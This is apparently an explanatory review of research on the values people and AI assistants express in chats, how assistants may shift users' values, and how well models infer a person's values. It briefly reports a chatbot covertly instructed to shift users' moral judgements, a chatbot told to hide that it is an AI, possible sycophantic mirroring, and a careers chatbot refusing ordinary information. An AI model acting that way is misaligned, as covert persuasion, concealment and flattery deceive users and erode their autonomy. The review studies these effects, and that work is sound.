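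The researchers also use residuals to compare the strength of different links. This is riskier because residuals grow with the amount of data. With ten times as many labels and the same percentages, the marketing residual would rise from 2.6 to 8.1 and pass easily, although authenticity would still make up only 5% of the labels there. In a sample of 308,210 chats, a high residual is good evidence that a link exists, but the percentages are a better guide to whether it is large enough to matter.

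Most published links between values and tasks concern Claude's values. The main results for users link their values to how Claude responded, which gives some idea of where less common values appear. Honesty, self-improvement and physical attractiveness were unusually frequent in chats where Claude reframed the user's concerns, many of which were about mental health or relationships. Community building and empowerment were typical of chats where Claude gave strong support, often while helping with personal or expressive writing. "Rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism" clustered in chats where Claude strongly resisted, usually because the user wanted harmful or explicit material.

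Some of these labels may not be values. Moral nihilism is the belief that nothing is right or wrong, and a user may claim to hold it only to get past a refusal. "Creative freedom" is a value but an ambiguous one, and it was associated with both strong support and resistance. Huang and colleagues suggest that it could come from someone who wants a more fulfilling career or from someone who wants violent content, so a reader would need to see the request to know which.

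### How often do two values conflict?

A list of the values in each chat doesn't show whether they conflict. Poole and Jahanbakhsh looked for such conflicts in the public WildChat logs, and the 25% figure mentioned earlier is their result, based on very few cases.

Researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to search 10,000 opening messages in English for requests for personal advice. It found 92 (0.9%). The model then rated each of Schwartz's 19 values as absent, somewhat relevant or central to each request. A request counted as a value tension if its central values came from at least two of the four parts of Schwartz's circle: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Of the 92 requests, 23 met this criterion.

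Because there are so few cases, the 95% interval for the share in WildChat is wide, from 17.3% to 34.7%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the model. If the model had wrongly counted five of the 23 tensions, the estimate would fall to 19.6%, and if it had missed five others, the estimate would rise to 30.4%. The 23 tensions make up 0.23% of all 10,000 messages.

The definition is also loose enough to include requests without any real conflict. Someone who asks whether to leave a secure job for a risky new company faces a real conflict between security and stimulation. But if a parent asks how to pass on the family's religious customs to her children, tradition and benevolence–caring might both be scored as central to the request. Those values belong to different parts of the circle, so the request would count as a tension, even though both values favour teaching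 the customs.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh call their estimate conservative because they looked only at first messages and only at requests for advice, so they missed conflicts that emerge later in a chat or during practical tasks. The reunion planner might ask for a packing list and mention only in her fifth message that her brother can't afford the resort. These omissions are a good reason to think that tensions occur outside those 23 requests. But the loose definition could have inflated the 25% figure, so it isn't a minimum for advice requests.

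Users also needn't have stated the values that are in tension. The model rated how relevant each value was to the request, which is closer to finding implied values. The 25% therefore can't be combined with the 45.1% from the Claude study to estimate how often users state two conflicting values.

### What users expect without saying so

Some of the things people want from an assistant become visible only when it fails to provide them. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) offers examples, although it examined a chatbot's replies instead of counting users' values. The study used 16,908 sessions from February and March 2024 with a careers chatbot that a major European public employment service had built on ChatGPT.

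Most messages were of little use for studying values. Trivial questions, such as how to make lasagna, and attempts to trick the chatbot seemed more common than genuine questions such as "Can I become a doctor at 40?" The researchers narrowed the logs to 1,863 sessions in the main local language, leaving out sessions that used a ready-made prompt, that the user had restarted, or that contained only one message. About 91% of the remaining messages were genuine.

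They chose 187 of these sessions in which users had mentioned something sensitive, such as a disability, money trouble or their migrant status. Human coders then read the chatbot's 593 replies in those sessions and noted where replies fell short. They found 32 types of failure, grouped under nine values.

| Value | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Attentivity | Suggesting teaching to someone who no longer wanted to teach |
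| Helpfulness | Refusing to give information about basic computer training |
| Coherence | Saying hello in the middle of a conversation |
| Constructiveness | Not mentioning how unlikely it is to succeed as a YouTuber |
| Courtesy | Addressing a teenager as "Dear Sir" |
| Prudence | Assuming that a user interested in nursing was a woman |
| Sensitivity | Missing the annoyance in "You're not serious, are you?" |
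| Truthfulness | Giving a wrong address and phone number |
| Clarity | Using abbreviations without explaining them |

Failures of attentivity were the most common, affecting 25.8% of cases, and failures of clarity were the least common, at 6.1%. Clarity is also the only one of the nine named among the ten most common user values in the Claude study. People readily ask for clearer text, but few start a chat by saying they value being listened to. They take it for granted until the chatbot fails to listen, for example by recommending the job they just said they want to leave. A count of stated values would tend to miss such expectations, even if they matter a great deal to the user.

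However, the nine values are the researchers' standards for a good reply. Motnikar and colleagues started from an engineering standard for ethical design and settled doubtful cases by discussion, which cut their list of problems from 1,034 to 585. The coders worked on separate parts of the logs, so we don't know how often two of them would have agreed. The sessions were deliberately chosen because they were sensitive, so the percentages don't describe the chatbot's ordinary traffic. The team had only the logs and couldn't ask the teenager whether "Dear Sir" was a problem.

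## Does the assistant shape the values that appear in a conversation?

A chat log is evidence about the assistant as well as the user, because everything the user writes after the first message follows a reply that may have supplied the options, the reasons or the wording. Suppose the reunion planner asks for venue ideas and doesn't mention money. The assistant recommends the campground as "more inclusive" for relatives on tight budgets, and she answers that inclusive is exactly what she wants. A labeller that looks for stated values should record inclusivity. She may have cared about it all along without having a word for it, or she may be agreeing so that she can move on to the dates.

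### How Claude responds to users' values

Users stated or implied values in 64.3% of subjective chats. Huang and colleagues had the labelling model sort these chats by how Claude responded to those values. The published percentages are shares of all subjective chats, so dividing each by 0.643 gives its share of the chats with user values.

| Claude's response | What Claude does | Share of subjective chats | Share of chats with user values |
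|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support | Builds on the user's values with enthusiasm | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | Works within the user's values | 14.5% | 22.6% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | Recognises the values and adds nothing | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | Accepts the concern but offers another perspective | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | Gently introduces other values | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | Opposes the values openly or refuses the request | 3.0% | 4.7% |

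When users brought values to a chat, then, Claude supported them about two-thirds of the time and resisted about one time in twelve.

The separate figures for strong and mild support are less reliable than their total. Human reviewers agreed with the response label in 90% of 80 test chats, the lowest figure for any label they checked, and they found degrees of support hard to tell apart. The labeling model also assigned "strong support" too often when users asked for persuasive writing, such as social media posts. Claude argues the user's case in these chats because that is the task, and the user may not personally hold the values in the writing.

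The amount of encouragement also varies between models. In creative writing, Claude 3 Opus gave strong support in 58.7% of chats, compared with 40.2% in the main sample, which was mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet chats. People who picked Opus may have wanted different stories, which could explain part of the gap. But if encouragement leads people to say more about what matters to them, the record of the same person's values would differ depending on which model they used.

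### When both sides express the same value

Huang and colleagues define mirroring as the same value label appearing for both the user and Claude in a chat. They found it in 20.1% of the supportive chats in which the user expressed a value. The rate was 15.3% when Claude reframed the user's concern, 9.2% when it resisted mildly and 1.2% when it resisted strongly. They report exactly 0% for neutral replies, which is odd because that category should contain tens of thousands of chats, and we would expect a value such as clarity to appear on both sides in at least a few of them.

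These rates leave out near matches, such as "family bonds" and "family closeness". They also include some coincidences, because Claude expresses certain values so often. The table compares how often Claude expresses a value overall with how often it does so when the user has expressed the same value. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published shares of value pairs.

| Value | Claude expresses it in all subjective chats | Claude expresses it when the user does |
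|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 69.1% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 54.8% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | about 49% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | about 37% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | about 43% |

These gaps are too large to be coincidence, but Claude may just be following instructions. If a job applicant asks for an authentic cover letter, the letter Claude writes expresses authenticity because she asked for it. Self-compassion, which Claude mirrored 68.2% of the time, is harder to explain this way, since few people request it as a writing style. Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring is an appropriate response to the user or a form of flattery, which models can learn from user ratings.

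### Who voiced the value first?

The labelling model reads a finished transcript and returns one list of values for each side. It doesn't record which message a value came from. Both lists contain "inclusivity" whether the planner asks for somewhere inclusive and Claude builds on that, or Claude introduces the idea and she takes it up.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They often assume that Claude's values depend more on the user's than the reverse, because the user speaks first and Claude is there to help. The assumption is reasonable for the seller who wanted shorter product titles, since he had decided that before he typed anything. It is less convincing for a long conversation about whether to change careers, where the user may start with only a vague unease and Claude may list the considerations.

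Recording the message number with each label would show who raised a value first, but not whether Claude's mention of it caused the user's. A user who brings up fairness just after Claude does might have been about to mention it anyway. Values in the opening message are easier to interpret because Claude hasn't replied yet. Poole and Jahanbakhsh get this advantage by studying only opening requests, but they miss details that come up later, such as the brother who can't afford the resort.

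### How Claude's values vary by model and language

Anthropic's July 2026 study, which compared three Claude models and 20 languages, shows that users don't all get the same assistant, so its influence may differ between them. The study's chats came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

Comparing 339 values one at a time would be unwieldy, so the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies that Claude labelled "warm", for example, often also received the label "encouraging" and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". The researchers used dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique, to turn such patterns into axes and place each chat on every axis according to its labels.

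| Axis | Typical values at each end | Where the models lean | Languages at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to deference, Opus 4.7 to caution | Arabic; English |
| Warmth–rigour | Encouragement; accuracy | Sonnet 4.6 to warmth, both Opus models to rigour | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance; compliance | Opus 4.7 to depth, the other two to brevity | English; Arabic |
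| Candour–execution | Intellectual humility; results orientation | Opus 4.7 to candour, Opus 4.6 to execution | Dutch; Indonesian |

Besides users' values, the researchers controlled for each chat's task and topic, so they were comparing how Claude treated similar requests, as far as the labels could capture similarity. The four axes account for 15% of the variation that remained, so they don't capture most of the remaining differences between chats. The ends of an axis aren't always opposites. The Decoder notes that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution.

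The differences between models are small compared with the differences between chats. On the first axis, Opus 4.7's average is 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6's is 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. If positions followed a bell curve with the same spread for both models, a random Opus 4.7 chat would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 chat about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. One chat isn't enough to identify the model reliably, but over thousands of chats, Opus 4.7's users get more unprompted warnings and blunt criticism, while Sonnet 4.6's get more jokes and reassurance.

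Anthropic doesn't yet know why Claude varies between languages. Some languages have much less training data than others, and the kinds of text also differ. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms, which could be what speakers of that language want.

### What this means for comparing users across languages

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Their next messages may differ too. The Hindi speaker might respond to a warm reply by writing about how far she hopes the business will go, while the Russian speaker might respond to a reply that questions his sales figures by writing that he wants the numbers to be right. A labeller would record ambition for her and accuracy for him, and a researcher could mistake the difference for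 a cultural one.

If users' values influence Claude's replies, a study of users that adjusts for Claude's values would remove part of the real difference between users. Anthropic's researchers adjusted for users' values to isolate Claude's, and their comparison has the same problem. If Claude's warmth changes what users say, adjusting for what they say can hide some of the effect of that warmth.

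Researchers could avoid much of the assistant's influence by comparing only opening messages, although people who have used Claude for months may have learned to phrase requests to get the answers they want. Labelling errors could also remain, because Anthropic's check for language bias was inconclusive. The check used 800 conversations translated into eight languages, according to The Decoder. Until someone deals with both problems, any difference found between the values that Hindi and Russian speakers state may partly reflect Claude's behaviour.

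### Do people describe themselves differently after a chat?

Logs can't show what a user would have said to a different assistant, or without one, but experiments can get closer to an answer. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how people see their own personality. This is different from their values, but they might reveal it in a chat.

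The researchers had 92 US adults rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 20 traits before and after talking to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half chose from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if money were no object, and the other half had impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular online. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers also had GPT-4o fill in the trait questionnaire 100 times and used its average answers as the measure of its personality.

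After personal conversations, people's self-ratings were closer to GPT-4o's, with the average gap per trait falling from about 21 points to 19. The gap also fell in the impersonal group, but by less than a point, which could have been chance. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

Psychologists often express such results as an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Li and colleagues report 0.51 for the shift across all 92 people but 0.22 for the personal group, even though the shift was bigger in that group. The figures differ because the 0.51 divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes, while the 0.22 divides it by the standard deviation of people's distances from GPT-4o. The 0.22 gives a better sense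 of how far people moved.

People in the personal group also became more alike. The average gap between two participants fell from about 27 points per trait to 25 (*d* = 0.31). The significance test treated all 1,035 pairs of participants as independent, although they came from only 46 people, so it overstates how certain the result is.

It is less clear that GPT-4o's personality caused the shift, because nobody in the study talked about personal topics with a human or with a chatbot that had a different personality. A pleasant conversation about their hopes might lead people to rate themselves as more cheerful, and a chatbot built to be agreeable probably rates itself as cheerful too. The two sets of ratings would then move closer even if people weren't imitating the chatbot. Longer chats went with larger shifts, but this fits either explanation.

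### A neutral chatbot can shift value priorities

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They recruited 200 US adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma from an online forum, wrote advice for the person facing it, and answered a different third of the questionnaire. Each third had one item for each of the 19 values. One dilemma was about whether to take a better-paid job in another city when the person's partner liked the city where they lived.

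AI was involved only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think, without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

The main outcome was a score for personal focus, which is the average answer on openness to change and self-enhancement minus the average on conservation and self-transcendence. Compared with readers' scores, chatters' scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). A rise of 0.43 is equivalent to moving three of the seven answers on the personal side up one step on the six-point scale. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power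 in Schwartz's circle. People's raw answers about caring for others barely changed, so they didn't report becoming more selfish in the ordinary sense.

In the third round, which had a new dilemma and no AI, the difference from the readers was close to zero. The shift had faded within a single session, which typically lasted about half an hour.

The advice also reused material from the chats. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the messages that person had received from the chatbot, and with those the same chatbot had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's content words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was five to seven percentage points higher for the person's own chat than for the other person's. People reused words and ideas rather than copying sentences. The reunion planner who takes up the word "inclusive" would be doing the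 same.

This is stronger evidence than the personality study provides, because the comparison group also read AI-written text about the dilemma. But chatting took about four minutes longer than reading, and the extra time spent thinking might account for some of the shift. Participants were also advising strangers, and people may respond differently when the decision is their own.

### Which changes last?

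Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found effects that lasted longer, but their chatbot was instructed to change people's minds. They asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After four of the ratings, participants discussed the act for five minutes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above 5. After the other four, they chatted about a harmless topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again after the chat and once more about two weeks later.

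| What the chatbot did | People in the analysis | Before | Just after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatted about something else | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The immediate effect sizes ranged from 0.74 to 1.58. Ratings of how much punishment the person deserved changed much less consistently. Participants found the persuasive and harmless chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the manipulation, but the evidence is weak, since people can like a chatbot and still realise that it is arguing for something.

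The two-week result is also less certain than the immediate one. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer again. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at acts that people had first rated highly but hadn't discussed. Those ratings held steady during the session but fell over the next two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between the two narrowed. Some of the persuasion may have lasted, but the simple before-and-after figures overstate how much.

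These were also judgements about particular acts, and someone can become more forgiving of one manager's nepotism without caring less about fairness in general. None of the three experiments shows that ordinary, undirected chats permanently change a person's values. Li and colleagues did not measure participants again later, and they describe the shifts they found as short-term.

Even a short-lived shift in users' values can distort a chat log, because users write their messages while the assistant is still influencing them. If the shift that Rahman and colleagues found on the questionnaire also affects what people type, collecting more chats from each person won't remove it. Averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal focus.

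## How accurately can a model infer a person's values from their chats?

After a few hours of casual chat with someone, a model can predict most of their answers to a values questionnaire to within one point. There is much less evidence that it can tell how one person differs from another. Yun and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing a model's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) with those of the 20 people whose chats it had read.

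### Twenty people and a chatbot named Day

Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and was instructed to behave like a close friend and never identify itself as an AI. Participants had to complete at least eight sessions of five minutes or more. On average they sent 159 messages over 24 days and chatted for 3.3 hours, about five times the minimum. They came from 15 cultural backgrounds, but the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks, and all were in their twenties.

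Day's basic instructions didn't mention values, but at the start of each session Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, read the person's earlier messages and wrote Day a strategy for the conversation. One version of the prompt for these strategies asked about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". A month of requests for spreadsheet formulas would probably give a model far less evidence of a person's values.

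Each participant answered the PVQ themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered all 57 items as if it were that participant, using only their chats. For each item, it had to write a reply in the person's voice, choose a score from 1 to 6, state its confidence and cite evidence from the chats.

### How close did the model come?

The model matched the person's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. If both had picked answers at random, with all six equally likely, the figures would have been 16.7% and 44.4%. Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about .58 between the model's value scores and people's own, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

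Accuracy varied a lot between values. To measure it for each value, the researchers used weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the model's answers and the right people's answers) / (average squared gap when the answers are paired at random)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the model did no better than if someone had shuffled its answers among the participants. The last two columns of the table show Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the three answers for one value are consistent with each other.

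| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Consistency of people's answers | Consistency of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | .48 | .64 | .53 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | .41 | .76 | .56 |
| Benevolence–caring | 47.6% | 76.2% | .33 | .65 | .80 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | .15 | .74 | .70 |
| Power–resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | .11 | .60 | −.12 |
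| Security–societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | .08 | .71 | .79 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | .07 | .78 | .78 |
| Self-direction–thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | .01 | .18 | .05 |

Averaged over all 19 values, weighted kappa comes to about .25. (The percentages fit 63 answers per value, which would mean 21 people rather than 20, but one extra person would hardly change the picture.)

The model's answers were about as consistent as people's own, with a median alpha of .78 against .72. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that chats can yield usable assessments, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate. For security–societal, the model's three answers were consistent with each other but nearly useless for telling participants apart. A model that bases all three answers on one general impression of a person will give similar answers whether or not the impression is right.

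The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power, a bias that Yun and colleagues think probably came from its training data. The chats may have contributed too, by providing little evidence about tradition. Only 6.3% of the 2,207 topics that a model found in them concerned culture.

### Would the average person's profile do as well?

For self-direction–thought, the model came within one point of people's answers three-quarters of the time, but its kappa was almost zero. The invented example below shows how both can be true.

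| Item | Four people's answers | Model's answers | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming one's own views | 6, 5, 6, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 0 |
| Being wealthy | 2, 6, 3, 5 | 3, 5, 2, 6 | 100% | 0.8 |

In the first row, the model gives everyone the same typical answer and is never far off, because nearly everyone likes to think for themselves. In the second row, it has learned something about who cares about money. The 63.6% figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of success.

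The rank correlation has the same weakness. If most people in a group put loyalty to friends above power over others, a single standard profile will correlate with almost everyone's answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that many of the 959 profiles in their US survey were similar, so they picked 152 that differed as much as possible for their experiments. A standard profile would therefore probably score fairly well.

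Yun and colleagues compared the model's profiles only with random and deliberately reversed ones, which are much easier to beat than an average of other participants' answers. A fairer test would average the survey answers of 19 participants and check whether the model came closer than that average to the twentieth participant's answers. The data for this already exist.

The kappa scores are the best substitute, because a model that gives everyone the same answer to an item gets a kappa of zero on that item. The average of .25 therefore suggests some ability to tell people apart, especially on humility and achievement. But it may overstate that ability, because the researchers seem to have pooled the three items for each value. A model could then raise its kappa just by knowing that one item is more popular than another. For instance, more people may want to be wealthy than want to own expensive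 things that show their wealth.

The questionnaire used to judge accuracy is also flawed. People's three answers on self-direction–thought were barely consistent with one another (alpha = .18), so no method could have predicted them very well.

### Did people recognise themselves?

Participants also compared charts of their values without knowing where each came from. In the final comparison, 15 of the 20 chose the chart from their own survey and five chose the model's. Yun and colleagues find the 25% notable, but with so few people, the true share who would prefer the model's chart could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

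Some of the five had doubts about the survey. One said she had misread several questions about leadership. Another said that Koreans tend to pick middle answers, and that she would answer more firmly if she took the survey again, as the model had. A third found that the model did best on the items where he had answered "it depends". People who preferred their survey chart often pointed out how little they had told Day about their lives.

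Earlier in the interview, before seeing any charts, participants had judged whether a model could answer new questions as they would. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same two questions for everyone, one about wealth and one about community versus individual freedom, and three that each participant had written to judge whether someone would make a good friend. Participants rated how much each of four versions sounded like them, on the same six-point scale as the PVQ.

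| What the persona drew on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random survey scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The chat personas scored only about 0.2 points higher than the survey personas overall, while ratings typically varied by more than a point between participants. The chat personas could also copy a person's phrases and mention their hobbies, which gave them an advantage unrelated to values. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect both a person's views and their way of talking.

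A high rating doesn't always mean that a persona is accurate. When one woman asked about Myers-Briggs personality types, her chat persona guessed that she was an INFJ, an introverted type. She is an ENFJ, an extravert, but she gave the answer 6 out of 6 and thought the guess was fair because Day knew her only from a chatroom. Another participant gave a 6 both to his own persona and to its supposed opposite because he agreed with different parts of each.

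The survey personas may be the more impressive result, because they were based on only 19 numbers, and several participants were surprised by how much a model could infer from them. The random personas scored around the middle of the scale, partly because their answers were pleasant and vague. A persona with average values might have scored higher.

### Silence, a kebab and a fear of shame

After comparing the charts, participants could read the model's reasoning for every PVQ item. Their reactions reveal several kinds of mistake.

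The model sometimes treated not mentioning a topic as not caring about it. One PhD student rated himself 5 on wanting his country to be secure and stable, but he had never discussed this with Day. The model gave him 2 and explained, writing as him, that it was "not really something I think about".

The task made this mistake likely, because the model had to give a score even when it had no evidence. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) ran into the same problem in *Value Faces* when they used models to rate the values in people's message histories. In pilot tests without a "No data" option, models gave artificially low ratings to values that hadn't come up. Adding that option to the PVQ task would leave gaps in some profiles, but a missing score is better than an incorrect score of 2.

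The model could also guess correctly without direct evidence. Another participant had never raised national security either, and both he and the model answered 5. The model based its answer on his love of strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was impressed by the precision. The model may have inferred his answer well, but 5 could also be a common answer to that question.

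At other times the model inferred values from weak evidence. It gave a 2 to a participant who rated being wealthy at 5, partly because he had told Day about a cheap but good kebab he had for lunch. "It feels super forced," he said. The prompt asked for evidence behind every score, which may have led the model to cite some even when the chats contained none. The model was also least consistent on wealth. It treated having the power money brings, being rich and showing off expensive things as separate, whereas people who cared about one tended to care about the others.

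The model made a similar mistake about power over others. One man had been asking Day probing questions, partly to get an interesting reaction. The model rated him 5, while he rated himself 2. It interpreted his questions as a desire for control, but teasing a chatbot is weak evidence of how someone wants to treat people.

The model also wrongly took shame as a sign that a person prioritizes her public image, a value Schwartz calls face. A business analyst told Day that she lived "as if I'm embarrassed to exist", and the model gave her 6 on the item about never being shamed by anyone, which measures face. She had given herself 3, because she doesn't much care what other people think of her.

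In some cases it isn't clear who was wrong. A historian rated caring for nature at 5, and the model estimated her rating as 2. After reading the explanation, she thought the lower rating had some merit, because she cares about nature but does little for it. But the questionnaire is about what is important to her, and people often fail to act on things that are important to them.

When the PhD student read that he never thought about national security, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." The explanation may have helped him notice something about himself, or it may have led him to doubt a value he does hold. Yun and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. After reading the explanations, other participants decided they had misunderstood some of the questions, and one said she would now answer as the model had.

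These reactions make it risky to test a profile by asking the person it describes whether it is right. The comparison with the PVQ avoids this problem because participants answered the questionnaire before they saw any explanations. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but this second main result is subject to the problem because they had just spent up to two hours reading fluent accounts of themselves.

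### A profile of one relationship

Even a perfect reading of someone's chats would cover only what they reveal to that chatbot. One participant pointed out that if she kept telling Day about her job, everything Day inferred about her would be based on it. Another compared herself to the moon, which always has one side hidden.

Koo and colleagues measured this effect in chats between people. Eighteen participants contributed 79 message logs, and a model built a separate profile of Schwartz's ten original values for each relationship. The researchers tested whether these profiles could identify which relationship a new piece of conversation came from. The odds of a correct match were twice those of guessing. For someone with four relationships, that would mean being right about 40% of the time instead of 25%.

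Before seeing any results, participants recorded how they thought their values differed between relationships. The differences the model inferred were also in the same direction more often than chance would predict. The effect was modest, but it suggests that some of the apparent error in a chat profile reflects real differences between how a person is with a friend and with a manager. People may present themselves to a chatbot in yet another way.

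### Can people agree on the values in a single text?

Labelling the values in one conversation looks easier than profiling a person. Huang and colleagues had reviewers check the labels on 80 Claude chats, and they accepted the user-value labels in 75 of them (93.8%). The better-known figure of 98.8% is for the values Claude expressed. With a sample of 80 chats, the true acceptance rate for user values is probably between about 86% and 97%.

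But accepting a label is easier than choosing one. A reviewer who sees "family bonds" beside the reunion planner's message will probably agree with it, but might have written "togetherness" or "fairness" without the suggestion. If the 80 chats resembled the rest of the sample, the labelling model also found no user value in about 44 of them, and it is fairly easy to agree that a request for tidier code states no value. Huang and colleagues also didn't test how often two reviewers would have reached the same verdict independently.

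*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) shows how much a model's measured agreement with people depends on how agreement is counted. Two language models had agreed on a label for each of 1,000 short Russian texts about everyday situations. Twelve people then picked the main value in the texts from Schwartz's original ten, with two people judging each text. At least one of the two chose the models' label for 95.0% of the texts, but both did so for only 61.1%. The two people agreed with each other on 62.4% of the texts, or a kappa of .58 after correcting for chance agreement.

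Values are harder to label when the list of possible values is longer or the text is vaguer. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used Huang and colleagues' extraction prompt with a different model to label the values in assistants' replies. They then had three people check each of 100 replies for each of 15 values. The annotators saw the model's label among three decoys and could choose any, all or none of the four.

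Annotators confirmed only about 77% of the labels, even when one annotator's vote was enough to confirm a label. In 46% of the examples, they disagreed about whether any value was present. The confirmation rate ranged from 99% for violence to 38% for empathy. Arora and colleagues suspect that people overlook empathy because they expect it of every chatbot, and they note that Huang and colleagues' reviewers had similar trouble with an assistant's default values. These results show that the 93.8% figure may be too high, but they don't disprove it, because they concern replies rather than users and a weaker model than Claude did the labelling.

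### Readers bring their own values

The largest study of disagreement, *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly social media posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. Each person rated 30 posts after a short training course and a test, and most posts had about six raters. The study measured how closely each person's ordering of the 19 values in a post matched other orderings.

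| Person's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no extra training | .165 |
| Another person | .201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | .260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts with high agreement | .294 |
| The fine-tuned model, adjusted to that person | .334 |

All these numbers are low, partly because of the measure. Most values don't appear in most posts, so ratings contain many zeros and a small change can reorder the list. Epstein and colleagues advise comparing the numbers with one another instead of judging each on its own.

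On that basis, the untrained model agreed with people a little less than they agreed with each other, and the fine-tuned one agreed with them more. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) also reports a result in the models' favour. Across 4,503 of the same posts, the typical error in predicting the average rating was 1.45 for a model and 1.74 for an individual annotator. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite such results, from studies led by Jahanbakhsh and by Akaash Kolluri, as grounds for using models to label Schwartz values.

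A model can predict the average reader's judgment well without being a better judge of what the writer cares about. Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks, which is why the average of several raters also did better than a single person in Epstein and colleagues' data. None of the raters knew what the writers valued, so they could agree that a post about a charity run expresses concern for others when its author mainly wanted to show off a new personal best.

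Some of the disagreement came from the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. A reader who values security highly might see it in the reunion planner's question about cancellation fees, while another sees only thrift. Epstein and colleagues' best model accounted for such differences by using each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions to predict what that reader would see.

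*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined 13 models across 14 annotation studies and found that the models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about. If this holds for values in chats, a better model would fix some errors, but "I want everyone to come" would still be ambiguous, and someone would have to ask the planner whether it was about fairness.

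### The number of values depends on the list

The number of values researchers find also depends on how they ask for labels. Huang and colleagues, who gave their model no list of values to choose from, found an average of 1.48 stated values per chat. The annotators in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* had to choose exactly one main value for each text.

When Arora and colleagues gave two larger models a list of 15 values and asked which ones appeared in an assistant's reply, the models ticked 5.3 and 4.7 on average. These numbers aren't comparable with the 1.48 for users' messages, because replies tend to contain more values. But a list also changes the task, because the model only has to decide whether each value fits. If the list includes fairness, thrift and pleasure, the model can find some support for all of them in the reunion message. Without a list, it has to come up with "family bonds"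 itself and may stop there.

When a labeller checks a chat against a long list of values, an error rate that would look excellent for any single value can still produce many false labels. Anthropic's 2026 study used a list of 339 values. If a labeller wrongly marked 2% of the absent values as present, each chat would get nearly seven false labels, which could outnumber the true ones.

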